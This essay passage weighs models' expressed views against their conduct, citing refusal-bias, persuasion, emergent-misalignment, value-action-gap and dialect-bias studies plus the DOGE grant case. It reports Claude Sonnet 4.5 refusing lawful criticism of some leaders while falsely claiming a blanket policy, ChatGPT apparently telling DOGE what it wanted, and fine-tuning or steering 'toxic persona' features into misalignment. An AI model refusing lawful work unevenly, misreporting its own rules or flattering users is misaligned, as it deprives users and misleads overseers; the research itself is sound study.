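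A model could therefore lose points without expressing an antisemitic view, by refusing too curtly or by summarising a document without objecting to it. Gizmodo notes that Grok largely passed the survey questions despite coming last overall. But low scores also reflected antisemitic content. Some models responded to fairly simple prompts with video scripts in which a character said that "Jewish-controlled central banks are the puppet masters behind every major economic collapse". The ADL reasonably counts such scripts as harmful content even though a character is speaking, because someone could post the finished video on YouTube.

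Whether a buyer should adopt the ADL's rule depends on the product. A school has good reason to want a homework assistant that rebuts conspiracy theories when pupils repeat them. An archive that needs plain summaries of extremist pamphlets might find such rebuttals a nuisance, as long as the summaries make clear whose claims they are. People also disagree about which criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, so some buyers would want separate scores for that area.

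The ADL's ranking has changed along with its method. Its earlier report, *Generating Hate*, measured how far four models agreed with various statements, using 34,400 responses. GPT and Claude showed the most anti-Israel bias in that test. In the 2026 index, the ADL called Claude's ability to counter anti-Zionist theories exceptional. The model versions had also changed, so the two reports don't show how much of Claude's rise came from the new scoring.

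### When silence has a slant

A model can favour one side without expressing a view, by helping with some requests and refusing others like them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputes about content on Meta's platforms, looked for this in March 2026 by sending seven requests about political authorities to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority had done a good job, whether the user should support it and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the authority and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

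The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They named four targets in each place, such as a particular leader or the government in general, and repeated every request five times. Some requests failed for technical reasons, which left 13,524 responses.

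The models refused 34% of the requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. This gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for variation between models, places and targets, but they could estimate its size only roughly because the study covered just ten places. The gap also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of these requests for restrictive places and 16% for permissive ones, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%. GPT-5.2 refused almost the same share of both, 24% and 23%. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

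Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts, and one against King Charles in all five. It refused all five times for each of Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman and the King of Thailand. When it refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it falsely claimed that it couldn't make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country".

A refusal to write a flyer about Xi doesn't contain a claim about him, so it isn't an expressed view. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would find nothing unlawful, hateful, false or partisan in it. The reviewer would see the slant only by comparing the refusal with the flyers about other leaders. Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusals can make a system biased as a whole. The Oversight Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane, who might get less help with a protest against China or Saudi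 Arabia even though Australian law allows such protests.

Counting refusals isn't enough either. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places, but when they did give one, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments. DeepSeek-V3 took the favourable side in all 60 of its answers about China's authorities. The models were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments. Some of these answers may reflect concern for the protester's safety rather than approval of the government, a distinction that is hard to express in a yes or a no. Of these responses, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations or reasoning, compared with 12% for the permissive governments.

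The Oversight Board could not establish why the models behaved this way. Training data, later training and deliberate restrictions could all have contributed. Some refusals cited local law, and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté when it declined to criticise the King of Thailand, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause. Taiwan protects free speech, so its own laws can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. A general tendency to avoid politically sensitive subjects might explain this, as well as some of the refusals about China.

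The set-up limits how far the results apply to a particular product. The researchers used the models through cloud services, with the services' optional safety filters off and an instruction to follow the user's request exactly. A consumer chatbot with other instructions could refuse more or less often. The researchers also wrote only in English, from an Australian internet address. The language of a prompt can change a model's answer. Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust and made one of the ten models, though the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

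A developer could remove the difference by refusing to criticise any leader or by agreeing to criticise them all. Refusing would deprive users everywhere of help with lawful speech. Agreeing may make a model more likely to write about violence. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that never refused critical material, refused 73% and 72% of requests to write about violence, while every other model refused more than 90%. Two models are too few to establish a causal link, but a developer that trains a model to refuse less political criticism should repeat the violence tests before releasing it.

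## Expressed belief and harmful conduct

A buyer may find that a model expresses a hateful view and still want to use it, because it does its job well and treats everyone alike. The argument for using it separates a model's views from its conduct, meaning what it does to people or systems, and runs as follows:

1. A view alone harms no one.
2. Only harmful conduct justifies excluding a model.
3. This model's conduct is clean.
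4. So a developer or buyer may deploy it.

If harmful conduct is the only ground for excluding a model, and this model has not engaged in any, it follows that the model should not be excluded. The claim that views are harmless is meant to explain why whoever decides on deployment should ignore them.

### The official with a faultless record

Much of the argument's appeal comes from how liberal societies treat people. Imagine a tax inspector who believes that one ethnic group is dishonest by nature. She has said so to friends, and one of them has told her employer. Her managers review twenty years of her files and find that she treated members of that group the same as everyone else. Should they dismiss her?

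Many people would oppose dismissing her because her beliefs are her own business and she would lose her livelihood. A state that dismisses staff for their opinions could also later use the same power against anyone. And her twenty years of fair decisions are better evidence of how she will treat taxpayers than a remark over dinner. Others would dismiss her because taxpayers from that group who learned of her opinions would find it hard to trust her. But even they would probably accept that she has something to lose and that her managers owe her a good reason.

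A language model has a much weaker claim to this kind of protection, partly because it handles far more cases. If the inspector handles 2,000 files a year and lets her prejudice decide one file in 10,000, that would happen once every five years. A model with the same rate of lapses that answers a million requests a day would produce a hundred of them daily. In an office with fifty inspectors, a taxpayer who suspects one of prejudice can also ask for another, who has her own opinions. If every office uses the same model, a second opinion is likely to have the same fault.

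A model is easier to replace than an employee. The buyer may have to rewrite some prompts and repeat some tests, but competing products exist and no one loses a career. The buyer can therefore reasonably reject a model on weaker evidence than an employer would need to dismiss a person.

A model has no settled claim to freedom of belief. People defend that freedom because being forced to give up or hide a conviction harms the person who holds it. Philosophers still disagree about whether models believe anything, and developers routinely change models' opinions through training without being accused of persecution. A company may have a claim to publish a model, and users may have a claim to read what it writes, but those interests are separate from the model's freedom of belief.

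The comparison is also imperfect because the inspector airs her opinions after work, whereas a model expresses its views in the outputs that make up its work. An inspector who told taxpayers at the counter that their people were liars would be guilty of misconduct even if she then assessed their tax correctly.

Equal treatment is easier to test in a model than in the inspector. Her managers have only her old files, in which no two cases are identical, whereas a tester can give a model the same tax return ten thousand times and change only the name. If the name did not affect the model's decisions, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than exists for most people, though only for the version and task tested.

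The rule that only harmful conduct justifies excluding a person rests largely on what exclusion does to that person. Without that consideration, a serious risk of harm can be reason enough to reject a model, and an objectionable view may be part of the evidence for that risk. The rule is more persuasive for regulators than for buyers, because a ban takes the model away from people who want it, while a buyer's rejection leaves it available to everyone else. A government that could ban models for their opinions would also gain influence over what millions of people read. These effects on users are a good reason to demand proof of harm before a ban.

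### When the words themselves injure

A model's expressed view can do damage as soon as somebody reads it, unlike an opinion that someone keeps to herself, which plausibly harms no one. If a benefits office's chatbot tells a Roma applicant that her people are thieves, it has abused her, even if it then calculates her payment correctly. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a named teacher has a conviction for theft, the teacher may lose a job offer without ever seeing the conversation. In both cases, expressing the view is itself harmful conduct.

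Expressing an objectionable view directly injures someone in fewer cases than it might seem. Abuse needs a target who receives it, and defamation needs an identifiable victim and a reader who might believe the claim. The sentence "Immigrants are less honest than people born here" injures an immigrant who receives it in reply to a question about her visa, but does little to a tester who reads it among ten thousand sampled answers. A partisan answer about tax rates may annoy a reader, but annoyance is not an injury. The buyer of a public chatbot therefore has more reason to worry about direct injury than the buyer of a program that reads invoices and returns account codes.

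### Speech or product

When someone claims that a chatbot's words caused an injury, American courts have to decide whether to treat those words as speech or as a product. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from most government restrictions, including many lawsuits, but the maker of a defective product has no such protection. An early case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself, sued the company, alleging that one of its chatbots had caused his death.

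The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing its chatbots to the characters that players talk to in video games. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida refused on May 21, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She did not think that listing similar media was enough, and wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Courthouse News).

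The Free Speech Center reports that, in the Character.AI ruling, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to call the chatbots' output speech "at this stage", which left the company free to argue the point later. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Her position on speech was more cautious than the headline of one account, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

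Garcia's lawyers argued that output counts as speech only if it reflects a human intention to communicate a message. They cited an older case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which the court saw no need for anyone else to assert his rights because he could "clearly speak for himself". The company called the comparison misplaced, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The argument from intention has some force, since nobody at a developer chooses the individual sentences. But people choose the training examples, rank the answers and write the system prompt, so human intentions shape the output even if nobody intended the sentence that caused harm.

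Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got it wrong. An appeal might have produced a clearer rule, but *When Chatbots Talk*, by the Substack writer midwesterncitizen, reports that the parties have settled, along with those in similar suits in four states. Congress could instead pass the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* says the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers.

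Calling a chatbot's output speech, or calling the chatbot a product, would not settle whether to deploy a model with objectionable views. Defamation is speech, and its victims can still sue. Treating a chatbot as a product would make it easier to sue over injuries, but users might still have a right to receive its output, and a government that banned the chatbot for its opinions would have to address that right.

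### Changing users' minds

A view can also do harm by spreading to the people who read it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now very old. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of the model that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral.

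In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with a biased or neutral version of the model, and then gave their opinions again. One topic was a conservative cause, such as covenant marriage, and the other a liberal one, such as multifamily housing. The researchers used ordinal logistic regression to estimate how much each biased version changed the odds of a larger shift in opinion, compared with the neutral version. On conservative topics, the conservative version had a coefficient of 0.98 among Democrats, so their odds of moving further to the right were about 2.7 times (e^0.98) those of Democrats who had talked to the neutral version. On liberal topics, its coefficients were 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, so the odds for both groups were about four times those with the neutral version.

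The liberal model reduced support for the conservative topics in both parties. It raised support for the liberal topics no more than the neutral model did, because the neutral model had already moved both parties to the left on them. Instructing the model to be neutral evidently didn't stop it from influencing people.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed the model a first plan, discussed it with the model and revised it. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points.

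Participants in the opinion task mostly used the model as a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion, so the bias must have reached most of them through the explanations they had requested. A buyer therefore can't assume that a biased model does harm only when someone asks it about politics directly. Of the participants who talked to a biased version, 54% recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

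*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

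The AI systems moved opinion further than every group of humans. On the 100-point scale, they beat randomly recruited online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had spent about eight paid hours researching them. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

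The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

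In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. An effect of 1.9 points from one short chat is still worth taking seriously in a product that people consult every day. However, no one in the experiment had repeated conversations about the same issue over months, so we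 can't tell from it whether the effects would build up.

Both teams gave their models a side to take, and Hackenburg and colleagues also told theirs to persuade. The experiments therefore show how much a model can influence people when it argues for a view at length. An ordinary assistant with the same view may have far less influence if it states the view only when a user asks and then returns to the user's task, but the experiments didn't measure this.

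Persuasion isn't harmful in itself either. Few people would say that someone persuaded to give more to Save the Children had been harmed. Persuasion becomes harmful when the model spreads something false or hateful, or when it gives a whole population the same slant without their knowing. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a developer could influence a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A campaign could then lose help because a model refuses to argue for it, even if the refusal expresses no view. The Oversight Board found similarly uneven refusals.

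### A view as a symptom

An objectionable statement may be a sign of a wider fault in the model, even if nobody reads or believes it. The best evidence for this is emergent misalignment, the spread of narrowly trained bad behaviour to unrelated settings, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. If one change in training can cause both hateful statements and harmful acts, a tester who sees the statements has reason to look for the acts.

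In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for such a cause inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. Researchers can then steer the model by strengthening or weakening a feature while it writes. In these experiments, the feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment was one that, in the training text, responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and especially to those that try to turn the assistant into a different character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" because it seemed to represent a whole character rather than a single trait.

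During pre-training, a model learns to write many kinds of character, including villains, because its training text contains them. Fine-tuning on bad behaviour may then make the model more likely to act like a villain, including in ways that the fine-tuning examples never showed, which could explain how narrow training has broad effects. A model fine-tuned this way might insult a minority in one conversation and give dangerous advice in the next.

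Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned examples strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering in the other direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

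These experiments give some reason to worry about ordinary models. The features come from ordinary web text, so a model that nobody has tampered with is likely to have some of them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that fine-tuned models did much worse on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning helped predict where it would do badly afterwards, so some of the weak points seem to exist before anyone trains the model to misbehave.

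But researchers caused the misalignment in these studies deliberately, either by fine-tuning on bad examples or by turning up a feature. The 62% figure is the highest rate that Vetter and colleagues produced by steering, and it doesn't show how often such a feature becomes active on its own. A buyer also sees only one effect and has to guess its cause, which the researchers already knew. A racist answer could come from a toxic persona, but also from a line in the system prompt, sycophancy, or a bias in the training text that affects only one subject.

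Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 models have a broad fault of this kind and that 12 of those 20 give racist answers to open questions. Suppose also that 29 of the other 980 give racist answers for narrower reasons. Then 12 of the 41 models that give racist answers, or 29%, have the broad fault. Racist answers therefore raise the probability of a broad fault from 2% to 29%. That is ample reason to investigate, but a narrower cause is still more likely. Nobody knows the real proportions for commercial models.

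Further tests can separate the explanations. If the racist answers come from a toxic persona, the model should also do worse on unrelated tasks, for example by giving reckless medical advice or deceiving users. If they come from the system prompt, they should disappear when the tester removes it. A developer can also check whether features like number 10 are unusually active, but a buyer without access to the weights can't. Sturgeon and colleagues' probes distinguished role-play from emergent misalignment, which supports treating these causes differently.

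A buyer who skips these tests can't be confident that the model behaves well. The model may have made thousands of fair decisions about invoices and still have a broad fault that first appears in a task its record doesn't include. This possibility doesn't show that the model will do harm, but it is a reason to extend the tests before deployment and perhaps to restrict the model in the meantime.

### Harm without an objectionable view

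A model can also do serious damage when its outputs express nothing objectionable. In April 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. The grants were worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon described how DOGE had chosen them.

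The president had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects, and NEH staff had already rated the agency's grants for their connection to these subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no experience of grants or the humanities, wanted more grants to cut. He pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and explain in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure what ChatGPT understood by it.

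ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum aimed to create an "inclusive and impactful experience". It also flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the preservation of old Boston Pops recordings. It flagged a film about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans after the Civil War, because the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". DOGE used that explanation as a reason to cancel the film's grant, although the explanation is accurate and most people would find nothing offensive in it.

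Fox added ChatGPT's answers to the spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants. The government could not name a case in which Fox had read one of the explanations, disagreed with it and spared the grant. The acting head of the NEH, Michael McDonald, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that several made no sense.

Ascher (2026) writes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for ending all of the more than 1,400 grants. The opinion supports a narrower claim. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had ended solely because of a DEI label, and the final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings. Fox had also searched the descriptions himself for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", so DOGE might have ended many of these grants without a language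 model.

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had made any viewpoint-based classifications. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. She ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The ruling makes an organisation responsible for decisions it bases on a chatbot's answers, whereas *Garcia* concerned a developer's duties to people its chatbot injures.

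Most of the blame belongs with DOGE, but ChatGPT did the job badly. The words "at all" invited a yes, and McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have given the reasons it thought Fox wanted. If she was right, this was a form of sycophancy. A more careful model might have asked what Fox meant by DEI, or answered that a whale skeleton was unrelated to it.

The grantees also had the kind of protection that people who argue for tolerance want to give a model. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in about two decades at the NEH, and in those cases the recipients had broken the terms. McMahon held that disliking private scholars' ideas did not entitle the government to take back their money. But she noted that the government may choose its message when it speaks for itself. A chatbot that answers the public on an agency's behalf seems more like the agency's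 own voice than a scholar's, so an agency probably has more freedom to reject it for its views.

Screening ChatGPT for hateful opinions would not have protected the grantees. A tester could have asked what it thought of women, Jews or Black Americans and received unobjectionable answers, then watched it treat their history as grounds for reviewing a grant. A much better test for the work DOGE gave it would have been to run it on fifty grant descriptions that NEH staff had already classified and compare the answers.

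## A model's stated values and its behavioural record

A buyer who wants to know what a model values can read the developer's published specification, ask the model, or look at what it has done. The specification describes the values and behaviour the developer wants the model to have. The model's stated values are the answers it gives when asked what it values or what it would do. Its behavioural record documents what it has done in tests and in use, including incidents.

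A model's stated values can differ from its behaviour. Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applications. Its specification requires equal treatment, and its stated policy is never to mark anyone down for a foreign name. A tester then submits the same CV under two names, and the model ranks it lower under the Nigerian one. Only the test shows how the model would treat an applicant. The specification and the stated policy may not even be separate pieces of evidence, because if the developer trained the model on the specification, the stated policy largely repeats it.

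A clear enough specification is still a useful standard for judging the record. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), cited by Mahajan and colleagues, gave models scenarios in which the values in a specification conflicted. The scenarios exposed contradictions and ambiguities, and models resolved the conflicts in different ways. If a specification includes both honesty and kindness but doesn't rank them, a buyer can't say that a blunt model has violated it.

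### What people say and what they choose

Economists have long faced the same problem with people. They distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices. A shopper may say in a survey that she prefers fair-trade coffee but buy the cheapest jar every week. Gu, Wang and Han point out in *Alignment Revisited* (2025) that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, while context and trade-offs constrain actual choices.

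An observer also has to interpret choices, which requires knowing what the options were. If the shop has no fair-trade coffee, buying the cheap jar reveals nothing about the shopper's opinion of fair-trade coffee. If fair-trade coffee costs twice as much, her choice shows only that she doesn't value it at that price. Much of the disagreement about whether models live up to their stated values is about the options researchers gave them.

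Most of this research also uses "revealed" loosely. A researcher describes a situation and the model picks one of two written options, so the choice is still an answer to a question and has no real consequences. Such choices are closer to conduct than answers about abstract principles are, but they are very different from a log of how the model treated real applicants.

### Measuring the gap

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces a test called ValueActionLens. The test combines 12 countries with 11 social topics, such as health, work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each of 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, a language model wrote two actions per scenario, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

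Seven models then did two separate tasks. In one, each model rated how strongly it agreed with a value in a given scenario. In the other, it chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues used eight wordings of each task, averaged the answers and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

They scored the match between the two tasks with a measure called F1. If B is the number of cases in which a model rejected the value both times, and M is the number in which its two answers conflicted, then

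F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179. The two answers conflicted in only 14% to 19% of 7,392 cases, depending on the model, so these scores do not mean that models ignore their stated values half the time or more.

The figures differ so much because F1 leaves out the cases in which a model accepted the value both times, which were by far the most common. Suppose a model accepts the value both times in 80 cases out of 100, rejects it both times in 5 and contradicts itself in 15. Its answers match 85% of the time, but its F1 is 10/25, or 0.40. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3 on their data, so most models did only slightly better than chance.

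The low scores still matter to a buyer, who has most reason to care about the values a model claims to reject. GPT-3.5-turbo contradicted itself 1,421 times, and in 1,385 of them it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. When Claude Sonnet 4 contradicted itself, it usually endorsed a value and then chose the action that went against it. The scores also varied by country. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 in scenarios set in the United States and 0.47 in those set in the Philippines.

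But some of the mismatches look harmless. In a scenario about work in India, a model disagreed with "social power" as a value and then picked an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Many people who dislike domination would do the same in that job. One of the researchers checked 7,106 mismatches for risks, and the published counts of risky ones add up to only 480, of which 334 concern discrimination. A buyer would learn more from reading those 334 cases than from the overall score.

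Gu and colleagues compared general principles with choices in concrete situations. They wrote 23 general questions that allowed only two answers, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Ten paraphrases of each question gave an estimate of how often a model would endorse a principle, Pr(P). The researchers then described specific situations, changing one detail at a time, and counted how often the model's choices followed that principle, Pr(P | context). The deviation is the distance between the two:

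D = |Pr(P | context) − Pr(P)|

A model that endorses a principle in nine paraphrases out of ten and follows it in half of the situations has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 endorsed a principle every time and never followed it, which is a deviation of 1.

Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises steeply when a model abandons a principle it had almost always endorsed. It averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues take the higher average as a sign that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculated both measures from the same counts of answers, so neither can show what happened inside the model.

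Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one life to save five, and it had a driverless car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When swerving would hit two people, it kept the car on course. The researchers say this departs from its principle, but that principle covered only sacrificing one life for five, and a person could hold both positions without contradiction.

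GPT-4.1's answers to a question about bonuses are harder to excuse. The model agreed that pay should depend on contribution. Asked why a colleague who contributed 5% less than others insisted on an equal bonus, it chose the explanation that he wanted more money. When the prompt put the model in the colleague's position, it instead chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

### Changing the options changes the gap

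Both teams forced a choice between two options at some point. Shen and colleagues offered two actions and classified every averaged answer as agreement or disagreement, so a slight leaning counted as much as a strong one. Gu and colleagues required a yes or no, or an A or B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took no side in about 84% of its answers to their general questions, and the team dropped it from the comparison.

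Mahajan and colleagues examined what this does to the result. They used a list of 16 values that Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had drawn from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. To get a model's stated ranking, they asked it to compare the values in pairs. To get its revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values, and rated the values with the Elo system used for chess players. They then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

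ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

When the models had to choose both in abstract comparisons of values and in dilemmas, the correlations between the two varied widely, and Llama 3.1 405B's was about 0.2. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, but still made them choose in the dilemmas. The same Llama model's correlation rose to about 0.7 because the researchers no longer counted comparisons in which it had no clear preference. With 16 values, this means that the typical difference between a value's two ranks shrank from about six places to about three and a half.

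Next they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, and for many models the correlation dropped to around zero or below. Many of these models gave neutral answers so often that their few remaining choices were a poor basis for any ranking, so the drop doesn't show that they acted against their stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues did not repeat either of the earlier tests, so nobody knows what those tests would have found with neutral options. But their results make it hard to treat an F1 of 0.564 or a deviation of 0.371 as the distance between a model's values and its behaviour, because part of each figure may come from preferences that the models didn't have until researchers forced them to choose. Claude's exclusion also looks more questionable. Gu and colleagues attribute Claude's neutrality to a "shallow alignment strategy" meant to avoid criticism, whereas Mahajan and colleagues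 treat neutral answers as a sign that preferences are weak or depend on context. Either explanation could be true of Claude, and the experiments don't show which.

A gap remains even when neutral answers are allowed, because a model can still rank privacy high in principle and low in practice when the correlation between stated values and behaviour is 0.7. More capable models seemed to match better, but this finding also depends on the method. Among 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, capability had a correlation of 0.58 with how closely stated values matched behaviour when only the stated values part allowed neutral answers. There was no such relationship when the models had to choose in both parts.

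A tester can decide which answers to allow by looking at how the product will use the model. A forced choice is a fair test of a model that has to pick one applicant for one vacancy, because "depends" isn't an available answer in that product. A model that advises a hiring manager can rate two applicants as equally good, so its test should allow that answer.

Reminding a model of its stated values may not bring its choices closer to them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. A few models improved slightly, but many got worse, including the Claude models. A deployer who writes a list of values into a system prompt therefore has to test whether the model's choices have improved.

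### Polite answers and biased decisions

This objection applies less to studies of racial and gender bias, because they compare how a model treats two groups. Forcing a model to choose may exaggerate its preference for one verdict, but if it convicts one group more often than another on equivalent evidence, the difference still needs an explanation.

The best-known example is now mostly of historical interest. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They collected tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, and in standard American English. Some came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its standard translation. The researchers showed the models these texts and asked about their writers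 without mentioning race.

In one experiment, a text was the only evidence in an imaginary criminal trial. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant used the dialect and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. In another, they sentenced a murderer to life in prison or death, and chose death in 27.7% of dialect cases and 22.8% of standard English cases. They also tended to match dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. The researchers ran checks with other dialects and with texts full of errors, and found that a general dislike of non-standard English didn't adequately explain the stereotypes.

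The same models could sound unprejudiced. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the models gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Yet they associated only negative adjectives, such as "lazy", with dialect speakers.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, reduces the prejudice against dialect speakers. They compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models openly applied to African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives they associated with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models may have differed in other ways too, but the pattern makes sense, because raters can mark down an insult but can't tell from a single answer that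 the model would have treated another speaker better.

Courts don't try people on the basis of a tweet, so the percentages give little indication of how large the bias would be in a real system. They do show that a model can give only praise when a buyer asks it about race and still treat people differently by dialect.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in eight models, again including GPT-4. The researchers first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. When a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people was at fault, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

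They then adapted a psychological test of hidden associations. The model received a list of words and had to write one of two group labels beside each. Take a list with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant words and the labels "white" and "black". The bias score is

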